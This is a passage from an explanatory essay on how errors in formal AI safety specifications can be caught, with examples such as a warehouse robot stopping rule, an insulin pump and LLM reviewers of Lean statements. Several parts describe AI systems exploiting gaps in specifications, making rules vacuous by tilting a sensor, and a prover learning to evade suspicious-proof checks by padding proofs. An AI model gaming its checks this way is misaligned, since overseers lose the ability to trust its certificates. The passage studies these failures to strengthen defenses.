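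Errors that forbid too much will be noticed quickly, because a customer who can't book a skiing holiday will complain, but errors that permit harm may go unnoticed until somebody is hurt. Even then, it may be hard to show that the agent was responsible, for example if it gave slightly bad medical advice to thousands of people. Developers will therefore get many requests to loosen a specification and few to tighten it. This makes errors in an open-ended safety specification harder to find than errors in a theorem, especially the errors that permit harm.

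### Forbidding more than necessary

The best reason to think that safety could be easier to specify is that a specification can be conservative. If people can't say exactly which actions are harmful, they may still be able to describe a limited set of actions that are certainly safe.

Mathematicians do something similar when they prove a stronger theorem than they need. Wiles, for example, proved a result about a class of elliptic curves that, together with earlier work, implies Fermat's Last Theorem. But a stronger statement may be false, and mathematicians can't change the numbers to make it true the way engineers can change the agent until it meets a stricter rule.

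To see when this works, let $A(s)$ be the set of actions that are really safe in situation $s$, and let $C(s)$ be the set that the specification allows. Two conditions have to hold in every situation the agent can reach:

$$C(s)\subseteq A(s)\qquad\text{and}\qquad C(s)\ne\varnothing.$$

The allowed actions must all be safe, and there must be at least one of them. Waiting counts as an action, since an agent that waits can still let something bad happen.

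A strict rule can still fail the first condition. The directory rule forbids writes to almost every file on a computer, but it allows the script that deletes the developer's files when she runs it. To be conservative with respect to harm, the rule would have to stop people from running or relying on anything the agent writes, which would make the agent useless to them.

Combining narrow rules does not solve this either, because each rule covers only the harm its author thought of. An agent may obey rules about files, network connections and running time and still write a misleading report.

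The self-driving car in the earlier example takes 4 seconds to turn. In that time, an oncoming car that starts at 15 metres per second and accelerates by at most $a$ metres per second squared can cover up to $60+8a$ metres. The gap has to be larger than this, so a more cautious (higher) value of $a$ requires a larger gap.

| Highest acceleration the world model allows | Gap must exceed |
|---|---|
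| 3 m/s² | 84 m |
| 6 m/s² | 108 m |
| 10 m/s² | 140 m |

A more cautious model protects against more drivers, but it makes the car wait longer. If gaps on a busy road are never longer than 100 metres, a car that allows for 6 m/s² will never turn. This is a nuisance for an ordinary passenger, whose car can take another route, but if the car is an ambulance carrying a patient in danger, the delay may be the greater harm.

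An insulin pump has no completely safe option, because a person with type 1 diabetes can die from too much insulin or too little. Suppose a specification forbids a dose whenever the patient's blood sugar could be below 70 mg/dL. If the sensor may be off by 20 mg/dL, the pump must withhold insulin at any reading below 90, and if the sensor may be off by 60, at any reading below 130. If the sensor fails completely, the pump can't rule out low blood sugar, so it withholds insulin indefinitely.

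The designer could add a limit on how long the patient may go without insulin. But once the sensor has failed and that time has run out, no action satisfies both rules, so $C(s)$ is empty. The pump can sound an alarm and give a low preset dose, which is a compromise between the dangers of too much insulin and too little. A certificate would have to limit the probability of each danger, and forbidding more doses would reduce the risk of too much insulin but increase the risk of too little.

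Conservative specifications therefore make safety easier to specify than a theorem when the domain is narrow and the system has a safe way to stop. But they can make a system useless when nobody knows good limits on what might happen, and when stopping is itself harmful, there is no safe side to err on.

### Scrutiny and the cost of a mistake

A safety specification that many systems share can get far more scrutiny than any one training problem, including from lawyers, doctors and people the systems would affect. This gives it an advantage over most formal theorems, though not over one as famous as Fermat's Last Theorem.

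More reviewers help only if they notice different things. Suppose each of $n$ reviewers misses an error with probability $q$, independently of the others, unless it is an error that none of them would think of. If that happens with probability $c$, the probability that everyone misses it is

$$c+(1-c)\,q^n.$$

If each reviewer independently misses half of all errors, ten reviewers together miss only about 0.1%. If they all share a blind spot for 5% of errors, ten reviewers miss about 5.1%, and a hundred still miss 5%. These numbers are invented, but reviewers seem likely to share blind spots about harm, because a capable agent may act in ways that none of them has seen before. Reviewers with different kinds of experience would help more than a larger number of similar experts.

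Mistakes in a safety specification are also likely to do more harm than mistakes in a theorem statement. An error in a benchmark problem can distort a score, which the benchmark's maintainers can later recompute. A misstatement of Fermat's Last Theorem would have mattered even less, because mathematicians would still have had good reason to believe the theorem. According to The Next Web, Buzzard puts the probability that Wiles's proof is correct at 99.9% and believes the formal version adds nothing to the mathematics.

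People who rely on a safety certificate may have no other comparable evidence, and they may give the certified system more freedom because they trust the certificate. How serious a specification error is also depends on whether the damage is reversible. A developer with backups can recover most files an agent wrongly overwrites, so the directory rule compares well with a theorem in this respect too. Deaths are irreversible, so a specification for an agent that could cause them has to be right about such cases before anyone deploys the agent.

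## Which methods for catching bad theorem statements would work for safety specifications

Mathematicians and prover developers have several ways to find misformalized theorems before a suspicious proof turns up. Most compare the formal statement with something else, such as a list of known mistakes or a second formalization, so they can work for a safety specification only if there is something similar to compare it with. The table covers two examples from the previous section: the rule that an agent may write only inside one directory, and the requirement that it cause no serious harm.

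| Method | What it needs | Directory rule | No serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derive a contradiction from the assumptions | Only the formal text | Available | Available |
| Look for a counterexample | A claim that should be true | Available | Only for clear cases |
| Check for known pitfalls | A record of past mistakes | Available | Barely begun |
| Test consequences and cases | Verdicts that people trust | Available | Only for clear cases |
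| Compare independent versions | A second team | Available | Available, with many disputes to settle |
| Translate back, or ask a model to review | A clear description in ordinary language | Available | Vague |

Successful compilation doesn't show that a formal statement is faithful to the original. *ProofPatch* (Che, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a trial on 227 graduate-level statements in which an agent based on GPT-5.2 wrote Lean that compiled for 87.2% of them but was faithful for only 57.7%.

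### Contradictions, counterexamples and unused assumptions

To test for a contradiction, a prover keeps the assumptions $H_1,\dots,H_n$ of a theorem, discards the conclusion and tries to prove

$$H_1\wedge\dots\wedge H_n\Rightarrow\text{False}.$$

If a prover can derive a contradiction from a theorem's assumptions, the theorem is vacuous. The first DeepSeek-Prover paper used this test in 2024 to remove bad statements from its training data. Failure to find a contradiction is only weak evidence that the assumptions are consistent, because the prover may have missed one. A single example that satisfies all the assumptions shows that they are consistent.

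A prover can also try to prove the negation of the theorem, or search for values that satisfy the assumptions but not the conclusion. The software that Ammanamanchi and colleagues used for their benchmark audit tries small cases, such as the integers from −10 to 10.

Che and colleagues ran both kinds of test on 1,527 Lean statements with known labels for faithfulness. The tests flagged 47 statements, of which 45 were labeled unfaithful. The other two were labeled faithful, but they formalize the same textbook exercise and are false for *n* = 0, so their labels may be wrong. The tests found only about 5% of the unfaithful statements, and the rest were "true, consistent and about the wrong thing".

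The contradiction test works just as well on a world model, because it needs no outside information. Engineers can also rule out a contradiction by recording a run of the real system that satisfies every assumption in the model.

Counterexamples are harder to interpret for safety specifications than for theorems. A counterexample proves a theorem false, but when a simulated system breaks a safety rule, the fault may lie in either the system or the rule. The closest equivalent to refuting a theorem is proving that no system could follow the rule. This would catch the insulin pump's two conflicting limits, for example, but not a rule that permits too much.

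The tool that Che and colleagues built can also delete one assumption at a time and rerun the original proof. If the proof still works, it never used that assumption. This check flagged 38 more statements, for a total of 85, but eight of the 38 were faithful statements with a redundant assumption. The method may be more useful for safety certificates, because it shows which parts of the world model a proof relies on. For example, if a proof that a car avoids collisions still works without any assumption about its brakes, reviewers should find out why.

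### A vacuity check on a stopping rule

Even people with training in formal logic write vacuous requirements. Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016), in *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, asked such people to formalize requirements written in English. One requirement was that, at some time in the first 30 seconds, a vehicle's speed rises above 100 and stays there for 20 seconds. One participant wrote that at some time, *if* the speed is above 100, it stays there for 20 seconds. Every vehicle meets this version. If the speed is 100 or less at any moment in those 30 seconds, the "if" part is false at that moment and the condition holds. If the speed is above 100 for all 30 seconds, it has stayed there for the required 20.

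Now suppose a warehouse robot must stop within one second whenever a person comes within 2 metres. With $d$ for the reading of its distance sensor and $v$ for its speed, an engineer writes

$$\Box\big(d<2\;\Rightarrow\;\Diamond_{[0,1]}\,(v=0)\big),$$

where $\Box$ means "at all times" and $\Diamond_{[0,1]}$ means "at some moment in the next second". But the sensor measures in centimetres and never reports less than 20, so the world model contains the assumption $d\ge 20$.

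For the vacuity check, a prover replaces the response, $v=0$, with a condition that can never be true. The rule then means that $d<2$ never happens. The prover can derive this from $d\ge 20$, so the original rule holds whatever the robot does. The engineer sees the mistake and changes 2 to 200.

The check would have missed the same mistake if the sensor could measure down to zero. A reading of 1 would then be possible, so the rule would not be vacuous, but it would require the robot to stop only for people less than 2 centimetres away.

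The corrected rule passes the check but is wrong. If a person stands 150 centimetres away, the robot can drive towards them, halting for an instant every 0.9 seconds. Every one-second period contains a halt, so the robot can obey the rule and still hit the person.

A controller can also make a sound rule vacuous. If it can tilt the sensor towards the ceiling, the reading may never fall below 200. The world model allows lower readings, so checking the rule against the model alone won't reveal the problem. Engineers have to repeat the check with the controller included. Dokhanchi and colleagues also check recorded runs for this problem by testing whether the condition that should trigger a response ever occurred.

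According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), vacuity checks are standard in commercial model checkers, but no equivalent exists for the hand-written tests that decide whether an AI agent's work passes.

### Known pitfalls

Static checkers look for patterns that have caused trouble before, such as division by a value that might be zero. The checker from the benchmark audit recognizes only about 60% of the assumptions that make such operations safe, so many of its warnings are false.

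Ammanamanchi and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to filter the warnings for one benchmark from 427 down to 277. They report that the filter kept every known real problem. This is hard to reconcile with their test on 55 labelled warnings from the same benchmark, in which GPT-5.2 dismissed seven of the 42 genuine ones.

A similar checker for safety specifications could compare units. It would reject the robot's first rule regardless of the sensor's range, and so catch the mistake that the vacuity check can miss. Another checker could flag lookups outside a table's range, such as the one that made a nearly empty tank seem safe.

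People could start building a checker for specifications of harm from the failed formulas in the previous section. It might test whether a rule adds up small risks to many people or counts several copies of the same agent together. But it can't contain patterns for mistakes that nobody has made yet.

### Test cases and second opinions

People can often judge a particular action even when they can't define harm in general, so test cases are one of the more promising methods for open-ended specifications. Testers can also use a prover to try to derive consequences that any adequate specification should have. Che and colleagues mention ShadowBench, a mathematical benchmark that tests whether a formalization implies a set of hidden statements. For the robot, an obvious consequence is that it never drives into someone standing still. The corrected rule does not imply this, and a search for a counterexample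 could find the case where the robot keeps halting and starting again.

However, passing many tests is weak protection against a system that searches for gaps. If a specification gives the wrong verdict on a share $p$ of all cases, the probability that $n$ random tests reveal no error is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

For $p$ = 0.1% and 3,000 tests, this is about 5%, so after 3,000 successful tests on random samples, people can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 0.1%. But the system doesn't choose plans at random. Suppose it has a million possible plans and the specification wrongly permits 0.1% of them. The system will pick one of those 1,000 bad plans if that plan scores best on whatever the system is trying to achieve.

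A second team can formalize the same requirement without seeing the first version. A prover then tries to show that the two versions are equivalent or to find a situation in which they differ. For example, if the first version only requires the robot to stop driving and the second requires every moving part to stop, they differ when a parked robot is swinging its arm. This case shows the first team that it forgot the arm.

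Agreement between the two teams is less informative than disagreement, because both may have made the same mistake. A prover may also fail to determine whether their statements are equivalent. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) notes that its equivalence test certifies only some of the statements, so people or models still have to judge the meaning. For specifications that define harm, the prover would find many disagreements and people would have to decide each one, though their decisions could become test cases.

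Back-translation makes a formal statement easier for people to judge. In *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026), one model receives only the Lean statement and describes it in ordinary language. A second model checks whether this description and the textbook's statement imply each other. The first model must not have access to the textbook, or it might describe what the author meant instead of what the Lean statement means.

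For the robot, the translation might read "whenever the sensor reading is below 200, the speed must be zero at some moment in the next second". The words "at some moment" could alert a careful reader to the error. But if a specification uses a definition called `serious_harm`, the translator may just write "serious harm". A useful translation has to explain that definition and every definition it depends on.

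The comparison also needs a description from an independent source. In one collection that *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* examined, the system that wrote the Lean had also written the ordinary-language version of 1,834 of the 1,864 statements, so comparing the two mostly tested whether the system was consistent. The comparison would have the same problem if a model wrote both a safety specification and the summary that people approved.

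### Review by a language model

Ammanamanchi and colleagues had models check each of 92 problems from four benchmarks for six categories of error. Precision is the share of a model's warnings that were right, and recall is the share of real errors it found. F1 combines the two into one score, where 1 is the best possible.

| Model, with extended reasoning | Precision | Recall | F1 for wrong definitions | F1 for errors of formalization |
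|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.24 | 0.91 | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.30 | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.18 |

About three out of four warnings from GPT-5.2 were false. The published figures imply that roughly 15% of the 552 answers should have been "yes", so a reviewer that always said "yes" would have had a precision of about 0.15. But a model that reported a real error under the wrong category was scored as both missing it and raising a false alarm. Since problems had about one error each, this may explain many of the false alarms.

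Che and colleagues asked a different model, Qwen3.5-122B, the simpler question of whether each statement was faithful. It found 87% of the unfaithful statements. Its precision was 0.91 for textbook exercises but only 0.51 for graduate-level mathematics. An unfamiliar safety specification is probably more like the graduate-level mathematics.

It also helps to combine the model with formal tests. The model agreed with 40 of the 47 flags from the contradiction and counterexample tests. The tests were right in five of the other seven cases, according to the labels.

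The model wrongly flagged about 20% of all the faithful statements. Suppose it did equally well on a safety specification with 1,000 definitions, 20 of which are wrong. It would find about 17 of the errors and raise about 190 false alarms. Experts would then have to read about 210 definitions closely instead of 1,000, but about three errors would remain, and any one of them might allow serious harm.

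*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) reports a manual check of 50 verdicts by Claude Opus 4.5. In six of them, the model had overlooked a subtle error, such as one predicate in place of another. A similar error in a safety rule, such as "employee" in place of "person", would leave visitors unprotected. The model also rejected some statements that differed only in wording. Most of the 50 cases came from places where trouble was likely, so they don't give a general error rate.

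*Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) tries to make such reviews more thorough. Its model lists the conditions and conclusions of the original problem, then compares each with the formal version and looks for anything missing or added. The developers chose the model's final instructions after measuring how well the method agreed with people, so the reported agreement may be too high. The method also needs an original with separate conditions to list, and "cause no serious harm" has only one.

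### Remedies for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using several specifications, or a probability distribution over them, when nobody knows which is right. Suppose candidate $i$ has weight $w_i$ and the system violates it with probability $q_i$. If the verifier proves that the weighted total is at most $\varepsilon$, then for the correct candidate, $j$,

$$w_jq_j\le\sum_i w_iq_i\le\varepsilon,\qquad\text{so}\qquad q_j\le\frac{\varepsilon}{w_j}.$$

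If $\varepsilon$ is one in a million and the correct specification has a weight of 1%, the system violates it with a probability of at most one in 10,000. This bound doesn't apply if the correct specification is not among the candidates. For example, three versions of the robot's rule with distances of 1, 2 and 3 metres cover the uncertainty about distance, but all three may ignore the robot's arm.

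People could learn the weights from human judgements, but Dalrymple and colleagues warn that even unlimited data from most sources can't single out one set of preferences. Several candidates would then keep substantial weight indefinitely. The system can still be safe if the correct candidate is among them, but it may have to refuse many harmless actions.

Building specifications in layers is more practical for machines. Engineers first specify and verify simple parts, such as sensors, processors and brakes, then use those guarantees to prove properties of the whole machine. If the specification for the robot's sensor and its stopping rule both state their units, a proof that combines them would fail if one used centimetres and the other metres. Dalrymple and colleagues add that the whole is sometimes easier to specify than its parts. For example, engineers can state that a car must avoid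 collisions without defining what it means for its vision system to recognize an object correctly.

But a layered proof still has the limits of its top layer. If no rule mentions the robot's arm, every part of the robot can meet its specification while the arm hits someone. Layers help people find errors in how requirements connect, but they don't help people find requirements that are missing.

Dalrymple and colleagues also propose that models write specifications from parts that people have audited. Such an audit can go out of date when someone changes a definition. If a reviewer approves the rule "keep a safe distance from every person", and an agent later changes the definition of "person", the rule's meaning changes even though its wording stays the same.

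Che and colleagues developed their tool largely for this problem. It stores each approval with a fingerprint of the statement and of every definition in the project that the statement depends on. In a test on 229 pairs of successive versions of files from Mathlib, 118 of 12,898 simulated approvals had to be reviewed again. Comparing only the theorems' text missed 78 of them. People can also lock a statement so that the tool rejects any change to it. In 344 runs with an AI agent, the tool never let a changed statement through, but it had to refuse only 13 files, several of them for a leftover `sorry`. These checks guard against later changes, but the reviewer may have been wrong to approve the original statement.

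Simulation can help test specifications, though Dalrymple and colleagues discuss it mainly as a way to test AI systems. Developers train a system to do its job as well as it can within the specification, and people watch what it does. If the simulated robot keeps halting and driving on towards a person, they will see that the rule is wrong without reading the formula.

The simulator has to include whatever might go wrong. If it uses the same world model as the certificate, it will repeat that model's mistakes and, for example, show a nearly empty tank not heating up. Developers should also count how often each rule applied during the simulations. If a person approached the robot in only three of 10,000 runs, the stopping rule was tested only three times.

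### Surprising proofs as a warning

An unexpectedly easy proof can reveal a bad specification, as it did with Erdős Problem 124. Developers could look for such proofs deliberately by asking a prover to certify a controller known to be dangerous, such as one that never brakes. If the prover finds a valid proof, either the specification or the world model is wrong. This test would have exposed the model in which obstacles move out of the way of a car that fails to brake. It makes use of a prover's ability to find shortcuts, and it doesn't require developers to guess how long a proof should be when the specification is correct.

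The test covers only controllers that people already recognize as dangerous. A controller that heats a nearly empty tank might look ordinary, so nobody would think to include it.

A prover's refusal can also be a sign that the theorem statement is wrong. Che and colleagues altered 50 theorems, mostly to make them false, and asked an agent to prove them. The agent returned the file unchanged in 78 of 100 runs, but in only 25 when the prompt forbade giving up. Training that rewards accepted proofs but not justified refusals may also suppress this signal.

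Warnings of either kind help only if someone can respond in time. Nobody acted on the solution to Problem 124 before mathematicians had read it, but a self-driving car may have only a second or two between receiving a certificate and making a turn. A system that needed one certificate per second would produce 86,400 a day. If one in 1,000 looked suspicious, people would have about 86 to investigate each day, and the system would have to wait for each investigation. A warning comes too late if waiting is dangerous or if the system has already taken an irreversible action.

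Developers can do much of this work before release. They can hold the specification and the world model fixed, let provers search for suspicious certificates for weeks, and investigate each one before the system controls anything. Dalrymple and colleagues propose certifying systems for limited periods, which would give developers regular opportunities to repeat the search. The search would still miss an exploit that depends on a situation that first arises in use, which is another reason to have a backup controller.

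The warning also stops being useful if developers train the prover to avoid triggering it. If they discard every proof that seems too short and train on the rest, the prover can learn to add irrelevant steps to the same exploit. Deleting assumptions one at a time is harder to evade, but a prover could learn to cite the assumption about the brakes in a proof that doesn't need it. Developers should use suspicious proofs to correct the specification, and should not reward the prover for passing the tests that flag them.
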